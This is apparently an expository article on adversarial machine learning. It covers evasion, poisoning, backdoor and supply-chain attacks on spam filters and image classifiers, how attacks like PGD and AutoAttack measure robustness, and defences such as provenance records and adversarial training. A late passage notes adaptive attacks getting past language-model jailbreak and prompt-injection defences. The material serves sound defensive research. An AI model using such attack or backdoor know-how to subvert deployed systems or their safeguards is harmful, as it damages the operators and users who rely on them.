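# Adversarial Testing and Provenance Tracking as Defences for Deployed Machine-Learning Systems

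## Attacks on deployed classifiers and how their success is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A machine-learning classifier learns its sorting rule from labelled examples instead of having a programmer write it. Companies rely on such classifiers to stop spam, catch malicious software and check faces against identity documents. Each of these systems can keep people from something they want, so some try to get round it. The study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

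An organisation might run a mail filter that scores each incoming message, and the mail program uses the score to decide whether to deliver the message or move it to the spam folder. Users correct mistakes by pressing "spam" or "not spam". Because spam keeps changing, the operator retrains the filter every week on the newest messages and labels. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter that an organisation could run in this way, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes had over 700,000 downloads by then.

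### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can target the filter through the messages it classifies, the examples it is trained on, or the files and code the operator builds it from.

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. Spammers, for example, misspell words that filters penalise and add words that are common in legitimate mail. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a case from Gmail. A spammer noticed that when the same multipart attachment appeared several times in a message, Gmail displayed only the last copy. He put an invisible copy first and filled it with the names of reputable domains, which only the classifier would read.

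A poisoning attack inserts or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Bursztein reports that between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". Nelson and colleagues instead trained SpamBayes to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. SpamBayes compares the share *s* of spam messages that contain a word with the share *h* of legitimate messages that contain it. The word's raw score is *s* / (*s* + *h*), which is close to 0 for a word found mostly in legitimate mail and close to 1 for a word found mostly in spam. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "quorum" occurs in 1 spam message and 10 legitimate ones. Its score is about 0.09. If 101 attack messages, each containing an entire dictionary, are then added to the training set and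 correctly labelled as spam, "quorum" occurs in 102 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to about 0.91.

Nelson and colleagues made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail by controlling 1% of the training messages and filling them with a word list drawn from Usenet discussion groups. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because each attack message was as long as a dictionary. At 2% of the messages, the attack mail held about 6.4 times as many tokens (roughly, words) as the whole original set. They also describe a narrower attack that blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid. In a test with 20 target messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification 60% of the time.

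A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A spammer could try the same by putting an odd phrase in the footer of messages that his own accounts report as "not spam". He would need to influence both the training data and the later messages, but the filter would still sort everyone else's mail correctly, so the operator would have little reason to investigate.

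Supply-chain tampering changes the model file, the training code or a bought-in component. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes how organisations expose themselves to it by adapting pretrained models downloaded from sources they cannot vouch for, or by outsourcing the whole training job. A dishonest supplier can then plant a backdoor without altering any user reports. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as "model poisoning", but it is useful to distinguish it from bad training data because the remedies differ.

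*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates research on these attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to a message could fool the linear classifiers in spam filters. Gradient-based attacks followed with *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013. It used the slope of the classifier's score to find the small changes to an input that would lower that score fastest, and tested this on several kinds of classifier, including neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues independently found much the same for deep image-recognition networks, and the attention their result drew in 2014 accounts for most of the field's present size.

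### What a threat model contains

Calling a filter "secure" means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

Attackers have different goals. A spammer who wants his message delivered seeks what Biggio and Roli call an integrity violation. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is an availability violation, since it keeps legitimate mail from reaching the user. Nelson and colleagues point out that it can serve the spammer just as well, because a user who keeps losing real mail will switch the filter off. An attacker may also want private information about the model or the people in its training data.

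As to knowledge, the usual division is between a white-box attack, made with access to the model's parameters, and a black-box attack, made without it. A black-box attacker can often manage with a transfer attack: he trains a substitute model on similar data, works out the attack there, and then uses it on the real target. Biggio and Roli object to the idea that anyone attacks with "zero knowledge". Whoever attacks a mail filter knows that it sorts mail, and can guess that it looks at words, links and senders. White-box tests are still worth running even though few real attackers have such access, because they give the defender something near the worst case. (An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat, is the harder test of a defence.)

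What the attacker can change matters most in practice. Tests of evasion usually set a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the test allows, such as a maximum change per pixel for an image or a maximum number of added words for a message. The altered input must also still serve its purpose, so spam must still carry its advertisement and malicious software must still run. This makes methods invented for images hard to apply to email. An attacker can calculate an ideal change to the numbers a filter uses to represent a message, but has to send text. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes *magic word* attacks, which translate the calculated change into words to add to the email.

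The value of a result can depend on small details of its threat model. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues let their attacker write message bodies but not headers, and assumed that attack mail always enters the training set labelled as spam. They acknowledged that "not spam" labels could enable more powerful attacks. The groups that attacked Gmail in 2017 were supplying those labels, so a defence that does well under the 2008 assumptions has not yet been tested against the attack that Gmail's operators saw.

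### Four measures and their denominators

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The false-positive rate of a mail filter is the share of legitimate messages that it marks as spam, and the false-positive rate of an attack detector is the share of harmless inputs that it flags as attacks.

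Suppose testers run 1,000 messages through a filter and it gets 900 right, a clean accuracy of 90%. They then alter every message within the budget, and the filter gets 630 right, a robust accuracy of 63%. Assume that no message which the filter had wrong before comes out right afterwards. The attack has then defeated 270 of the 900 messages that it had any chance of defeating:

(90 − 63) / 90 = 30%

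Total error under attack includes messages the filter already got wrong before the attack. It was 370 of 1,000 messages, or 37%, of which 100 were already wrong and 270 were errors added by the attack. Dividing those 270 by all 1,000 messages gives 27%. All of these percentages come from one test of one filter.

Published papers differ in this way. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against the recognition of objects in radar images, divides by the number of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, which would give 30% on the numbers above. *SoundBreak* (2026), on sound-based attacks against models that combine audio, video and text, defines the rate the same way, so that the model's ordinary errors do not inflate it. But *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), on systems that recognise a radio transmitter by its signal,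 counts every wrong label under attack and divides by the number of all test signals, which would give 37%. A model with 60% clean accuracy would therefore show a "success rate" of 40% even without an attack.

An attack success rate calculated only over correctly classified inputs can be misleading. Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 70% and leaves robust accuracy at 63%. The attack success rate falls from 30% to 10%, even though the classifier gets no more messages right under attack and misclassifies 200 more in every 1,000 in ordinary use. Evaluations therefore need to report clean and robust accuracy alongside the success rate.

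Sometimes the natural denominator is instead the set of messages that a filter currently blocks. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites an earlier finding that adding a relatively small number of words can let through around 50% of currently blocked spam. If a filter normally blocks 98 of every 100 spam messages, letting through half of those raises the number delivered from 2 to 51. The user then receives about 25 times as much spam, an increase that is hard to see from the 50% figure alone.

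Robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, and sketch two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross because the one with better clean accuracy loses accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger. An operator who compared them only on clean data would choose the one that is less accurate under strong attacks.

An attacker can deliberately cause false positives, and an operator who sees half of all harmless traffic flagged will soon stop reading the alerts. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) alters texts so that an attack detector flags them while the classifier behind it still labels them correctly. Depending on the data, false-positive rates under attack were 40 to 80% in one detector, 12 to 69% in another and 19 to 52% in a third. The detectors had made some errors on the same texts before the attack, so it did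 not cause all of these false positives.

Measuring an attack's success requires testers to know when it has worked. For a mail filter they can, since each message has a true label. An attack on a language model succeeds when the model produces something undesirable, and testers often leave that decision to an automatic judge, which makes mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) works through a case in which a judge's uneven error rates push the expected attack success rate above its true value for one model, to 60%, and below it for another, to 46%. It concludes that even using the same judge for both models does not make such rates comparable.

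### What each defence can do in principle

In a robustness test, the defender attacks the model before an adversary does, to find inputs that fool it and estimate how common they are under one threat model. The weaknesses remain until someone retrains the model, adds a rule or takes it out of service. One option is adversarial training, in which the operator trains the model on attacked inputs paired with their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the more promising defences against evasion, though it requires more computing and usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

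Keeping records is a different kind of defence, and "provenance" covers three sorts of record. Data provenance records where each training example came from and what anyone has done to it since. For the mail filter, it records which account reported a message, when, and with what label. With this record, an operator can limit how much any one account contributes to the training set, as Bursztein advises, or discard a block of accounts that turn out to belong to a spammer.

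Model provenance is a record of the data, code and steps that produced a model file. The operator can use it to check that the file on the mail server is the one last week's training run produced. This check is only as reliable as the record, so people add attestation, a signed statement that others can check, describing what software or hardware did to a file.

Inference provenance is a record of how a model's internal units responded while it processed one input. For a mail filter, the record covers a single message, not the filter's history. The operator can compare the responses to a doubtful message with those to ordinary mail, and hold the message back if the responses to it look unusual.

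Records of training data do not protect an untampered model from evasion. The spammer with the invisible attachment would have got past a filter even if its training data had been unpoisoned, its code reviewed and its file correctly signed. A record of origin also does not show that data is accurate. If a real account reports spam as legitimate, the record will correctly name the account, but the label will still be false. Vassilev and colleagues suggest provenance and attestation for datasets "once sanitized". The order matters because a signature on a poisoned dataset shows only that the data has not changed since it was signed.

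| Attack | Robustness test | Adversarial training | Data provenance | Model provenance | Inference provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Finds inputs that fool the model | Lowers success for the kinds of change in training | No help | No help | May flag an unusual response |
| Poisoning | Finds damage if the test inputs touch it | Not designed for it | Helps to find and remove suspect sources | Identifies the dataset behind a bad model | Little help if the damage is general |
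| Backdoor | Misses it unless the tester hits on the trigger | Not designed for it | Helps if it came in with the data | Helps if it came in with a file or code | May flag inputs that carry the trigger |
| Supply-chain tampering | Finds only changes that alter test results | Not designed for it | Helps if someone altered stored data | Exposes a file that does not match its record | May show a change from earlier behaviour |

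An operator can also screen training data by its effect on the classifier, whatever its source. Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each candidate message and rejected any message that clearly made the results worse. In a preliminary experiment, this test caught every dictionary-attack message and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the attack on a single expected email, because that email had not yet arrived and so could not be in the validation set.

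## How an adversarial robustness test works

Researchers developed most robustness tests on image classifiers. An attacker can slightly raise or lower each pixel's value without changing how the picture looks to a person. The tests often use two public sets of labelled pictures, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes, and is considerably harder to classify.

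A test starts with a threat model and a perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10, the attacker usually has white-box access and may change every colour value in the image, but none by more than 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Researchers write this limit as ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ask for claims specific enough for others to test, such as 90% accuracy against an attacker with full access and ε = 0.031. They also consider it meaningless to limit the attacker's computing power artificially. A defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

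### Searching for the worst change

Take an image *x* with the correct label *y*. The tester looks for the allowed image *z* on which the classifier does worst:

maximise *L*(*z*, *y*) over all *z* with |*z*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value *i*

*L* is the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. The most common loss is cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Testers use the loss because it changes gradually as the image changes, whereas the classifier's answer switches abruptly between right and wrong, which doesn't show them how to alter the image. Anyone with the model's parameters can compute the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise as each value in the image increased slightly on its own.

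The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient once. It moves every value by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss:

*z* = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*))

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as a crude one-step answer to the maximisation problem. Their own attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

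*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which resets any value that exceeds the budget to the nearest allowed one.

An invented input with only two values is enough to show a step. Let *a* and *b* be the changes to the two values, with a budget of 1 for each, so that the allowed changes form a square. Suppose the loss is *L* = *a* + 0.2*b* − *ab* and the classifier errs once the loss exceeds 1.2. The gradient is then (1 − *b*, 0.2 − *a*). Say the attack has reached (1, 0) and α is 0.5. The gradient there is (1, −0.8), so the attack adds 0.5 to the first value and subtracts 0.5 from the second, which gives (1.5, −0.5). The first value is now over the budget and the projection sets it back to 1. At the new point, (1, −0.5), the loss is 1.4 and the classifier gets the input wrong. This was the third step of the following run:

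| Step | Start | Gradient | Before projection | After projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.8) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 1.4 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.8) | (1.5, −1) | (1, −1) | 1.8 |

The single-step attack would have moved straight to (1, 1), where the loss is only 0.2, because the gradient at the start does not show that the second value should eventually decrease. PGD would also have failed if the tester had stopped it after two steps.

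PGD can also get stuck on a low peak of the loss, so testers usually restart it from several random points. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated higher peaks. They also based their version of adversarial training on PGD.

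Their conjecture assumes that the gradient is usable, but sometimes rounding makes it unusable. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. If the top three scores are 10, 8 and 5, the first label gets a probability of about 88%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every decision the same, but the computer then rounds the first probability to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero, and PGD can't update the input. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 model with nearly this problem. A gradient attack on its cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while other attacks lowered it to about 40%.

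Their remedy is a loss that divides the gap between the first and second scores by the gap between the first and third. In the example, this ratio is 2/5 before the multiplication and 200/500 after it, so rescaling has no effect. They also wrote a version of PGD, Auto-PGD, that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. Across 43 models, the new step rule lowered average measured robust accuracy by about 1 to 2 percentage points compared with the best fixed step size. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to the new loss had a larger effect, lowering the average by another 5.5 points, from 54.0% to 48.5%.

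### Attacks that need no gradient

A query attack sends altered inputs to the target model and uses the outputs to guide further changes. Some versions use the model's output probabilities, and others need only the final label. These attacks are slower than PGD, but they are useful even to a tester with full access because they do not rely on the model's gradients, which may be useless.

A transfer attack, built on a substitute model, takes even less effort, but it is a weak test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that two networks with the same design can end up quite different inside if training starts from different random values. In their experience, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. A transfer attack will therefore rarely refute a claim of 45% robust accuracy, even if the claim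 is badly wrong.

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's test suite, combines four attacks and leaves the tester nothing to tune:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on the ratio-based loss, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong labels.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, a query attack that tries random changes, with 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Different attacks break different images, so reporting only the most successful attack's result will overstate robustness. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 32.3% under the second attack and 20.4% under Square Attack, but only 18.5% of images survived all four.

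Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 models from published papers, not counting defences with a random component. Measured robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13. One MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The exception scored 0.03 points higher than reported, and its designers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation.

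### What a failed attack proves

True robust accuracy, for a given set of test inputs and a given budget, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within that budget. When an attack succeeds on an image, the tester has an example in hand, and that image is certainly not robust. When it fails, there may be no damaging change, or there may be one that the attack missed. The measured figure counts both kinds of image as robust, so it can be too high but never too low:

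true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. AutoAttack lowered the figure to 44.04%, so the earlier attack had missed successful perturbations for at least 3 in every 100 test images. The true figure could still be well below 44%, though that is less plausible because many later attacks failed to get much lower.

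A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change to an input can alter the model's label. Croce and Hein's comparison includes an MNIST model with such a proof for 93.32% of test images. AutoAttack measured the model's robust accuracy at 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. The bounds are less than one percentage point apart, and few models have bounds this tight.

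The inequality holds only for the inputs tested and the changes allowed by the threat model. It does not apply to an attacker who rotates the image or exceeds ε. If the tester generalises to other images from a result of around 45% on 1,000 images, sampling alone adds an uncertainty of about 3 points either way.

Defenders therefore have the harder task. As Athalye and colleagues put it, one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. In practice, the best available substitute for such a proof is an adaptive attack on the finished defence. If the defender then changes the defence, the tester has to redo the attack.

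### Three rounds of re-testing

Between 2017 and 2020, overlapping groups of researchers attacked published defences this way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting attacked images. They attacked each detector first without taking it into account, then with full knowledge of it, and, where it was informative, with knowledge of its design but not its parameters. Six did significantly worse than their designers had believed, even against the attack that ignored them. The attacks with full knowledge broke all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST.

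One of these detectors was a version of the classifier trained with an extra label for attacked images. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks aimed at the original classifier. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the version with the extra label and succeeded every time. On average, they had to change the image only about 10% more than for the original classifier.

The hardest detector to beat ran each image through the network many times, randomly switching off some units, and flagged images whose results varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the attacked images. They traced this to a loss function that was hard to optimise. After they changed it so that the attack had to fool many random versions of the network at once, 98% of attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be about five times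 larger than without the detector, but people still could not see them. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first adaptive attack, they would have wrongly reported that the defence worked.

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences that were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what the researchers call *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that the defence leaves the attacker without a useful gradient but does not remove the damaging inputs. The gradient may be missing or wrong because some step in the defence cannot be differentiated, it may vary at random because the defence does, or it may vanish or explode over a very long computation. The researchers bypassed six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

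Thermometer encoding is a defence with a missing gradient. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they ran the classifier, but calculated the gradient as if the row changed smoothly with the colour value. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy on images that the classifier had originally got right. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices and reduced that accuracy to zero.

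The original results often contained clues that an attack was defective. In the thermometer paper, attack images made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did. Full access to a model can't make an attacker worse off, so the white-box attack must have been defective. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of the same problem. A single-step attack may beat an iterated one, or random guessing may find failures that the gradient attack missed. If an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image doesn't reduce accuracy to zero, something is also wrong with it.

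The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The original claim for one of them was only about 15% accuracy at half the usual budget.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past every one, although nearly all the papers had reported an adaptive test. Often a defence's designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues didn't select the defences by outcome, but they chose them to illustrate different strategies, so the result isn't a failure rate for published defences in general.

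One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to make gradients useless to attackers. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps between flat stretches and the gradient is a poor guide to the loss beyond the next jump. The designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image at every step, and after 100 steps accuracy was 0.16%.

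AutoAttack had only partly broken this defence. When Croce and Hein ran it on a model with the same defence and a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, robust accuracy fell to 18.5%. This showed that the reported figure was wrong, but AutoAttack still missed most of the remaining vulnerable inputs. The two groups may not have used exactly the same trained network, but most of the difference between their results probably comes from the attack.

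### A defence that standard attacks overrate

*Dummy classes* are a recent variant of the extra "attacked" label, a defence that Carlini and Wagner broke. The newer defence adds a dummy label for each of CIFAR-10's ten real labels. During training, the classifier learns to label attacked images of trucks "dummy truck". In use, the system reads "dummy truck" as "truck".

This gives standard attacks the wrong target. They try to get any other score above the score for "truck", and the easiest one to raise is "dummy truck", which the system translates back into the correct answer. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, changed the goal so that some other real label has to beat both "truck" and "dummy truck". Their loss pushes both scores down together, with more weight on whichever is currently higher. They tested three versions of the defence, each built on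 a different form of adversarial training, at ε = 8/255:

| Data and base method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 70.71% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
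| CIFAR-100, Consistency | 72.29% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

CIFAR-100 is a similar set of images with 100 labels. The DAWA figures come from a 1,000-step version of the attack, while AutoAttack uses about 4,900 steps, so extra computing does not explain the difference. Even a 100-step version brought the first model down to 32.01%. The DAWA figures are also upper bounds, and a better attack might lower them further.

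DAWA also reverses the ranking of two models. Under AutoAttack, the first model looks far more robust than the one from Mądry and colleagues, at 58.61% against 44.04%, but under DAWA it drops to 29.52%. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in other ways, but a buyer who relied on the AutoAttack figures would probably have picked the less robust model.

Researchers have made the same mistake outside image classification. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested twelve defences meant to stop people from talking a language model into forbidden behaviour or steering it with instructions hidden in text it reads. Stronger adaptive attacks got past them. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested their own defence for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. A fixed attack succeeded on 1% of target questions, and an adaptive one on 62%.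 *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences against attackers who try to reconstruct a model's training data. Researchers had kept testing these defences with fixed attacks and fixed settings, and simple adaptations recovered substantially more of the data.

### What automated suites are still good for

Adaptive testing is laborious. For each of the thirteen defences they tested, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and source code, guessed where the weak point was, designed a loss function to target it and revised the attack when it failed. The result depends on the testers' skill and persistence, so two teams can honestly report different results for the same model. An operator who retrains every week cannot commission such a study for each new version.

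Croce and Hein argue for automation because they found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could produce poor evaluations, which they blame on the lack of a procedure that works without hand-tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises these guidelines, published by Carlini and colleagues in 2019, as calling for adaptive attacks, several different kinds of attack, and a check that each attack has run until it stopped improving. AutoAttack handles the other two automatically, but Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". DAWA is good evidence for their view, since AutoAttack failed there because it had the wrong goal, which extra steps would not have corrected. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences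 and do not claim that passing it is enough to establish robustness.

A fixed suite is good for comparing models. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that results are particularly sensitive to how testers configure an attack, so published figures can't be ranked when every paper picks its own settings. Croce and Hein found that several defences claimed to be more robust than the model from Mądry and colleagues were clearly less robust. One had a reported accuracy under attack of 57.23%, but AutoAttack measured 34.22%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies the suite to every entry. By 2022 it listed more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It gives the AutoAttack result next to the lowest accuracy that anyone has achieved, which lets it include results from adaptive attacks as people publish them.

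The attack software needs checking too. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) criticise tests that use unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computing. Their AttackBench runs different implementations under the same conditions and ranks them by how close each comes to the best possible attack, so testers can at least start from code that works.

Comparisons are safest between models of the same design, because the suite is likely to miss about the same share of failures on each. The suite is therefore suitable for catching regressions, where a new version of a model is worse than the last. An operator can run the same attacks on the same test inputs after every retraining. If inputs that withstood the attacks on the previous version now fail, those failures are real, and the operator should investigate them before the model goes live. A sudden improvement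 also needs checking, because the new version may be more robust, or a change in training may have spoiled the gradients that the attacks depend on. The operator can look for Athalye and colleagues' warning signs and run a query attack with little effort.

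## Adversarial training, certified robustness and their cost in accuracy

If a model fails a robustness test, the operator can run the same attack during training and teach the model the right answers for the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues developed the standard form of this adversarial training, which uses PGD, an attack that raises the loss in small steps. Models trained this way are much harder to fool, but they usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

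### Training against an attack

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, write the objective as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over θ the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the model *f*, δ for a change to the image *x*, and *S* for the set of changes within the perturbation budget. The inner maximisation is the same search for the worst change that a robustness test carries out. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the loss comes from attacked images. An exact solution to the inner problem is out of reach for a large network, so the training program approximates it:

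1. Take a batch of labelled images, typically 128.
2. Run PGD on each image against the model as it currently stands.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss, and go on to the next batch.

The program has to repeat the attack for every batch because step 4 changes the model. If it reused old attacked images, the model could learn to classify those and still fail on new ones.

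Most of the computing in adversarial training goes into the attack. Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computing as an ordinary training update. Gonçalves and colleagues use ten PGD steps, so each update takes about eleven times as much computing as usual. Some methods save time by taking fewer steps or reusing parts of the calculation. One of these, *You Only Propagate Once*, has 87.20% clean and 44.83% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to RobustBench. The model from Mądry and colleagues, with the same network design, has 87.14% and 44.04%. The shortcut did not reduce accuracy compared with this early method, although newer methods reach about 57% robust accuracy on the same design without extra data.

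At the other extreme, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Reaching that accuracy took a model with a billion parameters and a billion training images.

### Choosing a balance with TRADES

The min-max objective counts only the loss on attacked images. TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, counts clean accuracy separately. *SORA* (2026) gives its objective, which with β as the weight is:

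minimise over θ the average of [ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β · max over δ in *S* of *D*(*f*(*x*) ‖ *f*(*x* + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the model gives label *i* the probability *p*ᵢ on the clean image and *q*ᵢ on the attacked one, *D* is the sum of *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) over all labels. It is zero when the attack doesn't change the probabilities. The weight β sets how heavily such a change counts relative to an error on the clean image. The recommended value for CIFAR-10 is 6.

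Suppose two hypothetical models each assign one of two labels to the same image. Model A is confident on the clean image but gets it wrong under attack. Model B is less confident on the clean image, but the attack barely affects it.

| | Probability of correct label, clean | Probability of correct label, attacked | Loss with β = 0.5 | Loss with β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 2.83 |
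| Model B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Model A has the lower loss when β is 0.5, so training would move towards it, but model B has a much lower loss than model A when β is 6.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the same networks with PGD and with TRADES, then tested them with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, a small network, had 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy with PGD. With TRADES, its clean accuracy was lower, at 79.67%, and its robust accuracy slightly higher, at 47.62%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger network had 3.4 points more clean accuracy with TRADES than with PGD, and the same robust accuracy. The trade-off evidently depends on the data and the network, so an operator has to measure it.

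Another way to balance clean accuracy against robustness is to vary the attack budget during training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one model on a mixture of clean images and images attacked at several strengths. The larger of its two CIFAR-10 networks classified 94.19% of clean images correctly, 88.98% at a budget of 1/255, 69.40% at 4/255 and 48.27% at 8/255. Raising the share of clean images in the mixture increased clean accuracy to 94.56% and reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 46.63%. In the smaller network, the same change increased both figures by about a percentage point.

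### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues showed in 2019 that for some kinds of data no training method can avoid a cost. Their construction has two equally common labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time.
- Many weak features, say 10,000, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03*y* and variance 1.

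A single weak feature is nearly useless, since its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 also has a mean of 0.03*y*, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

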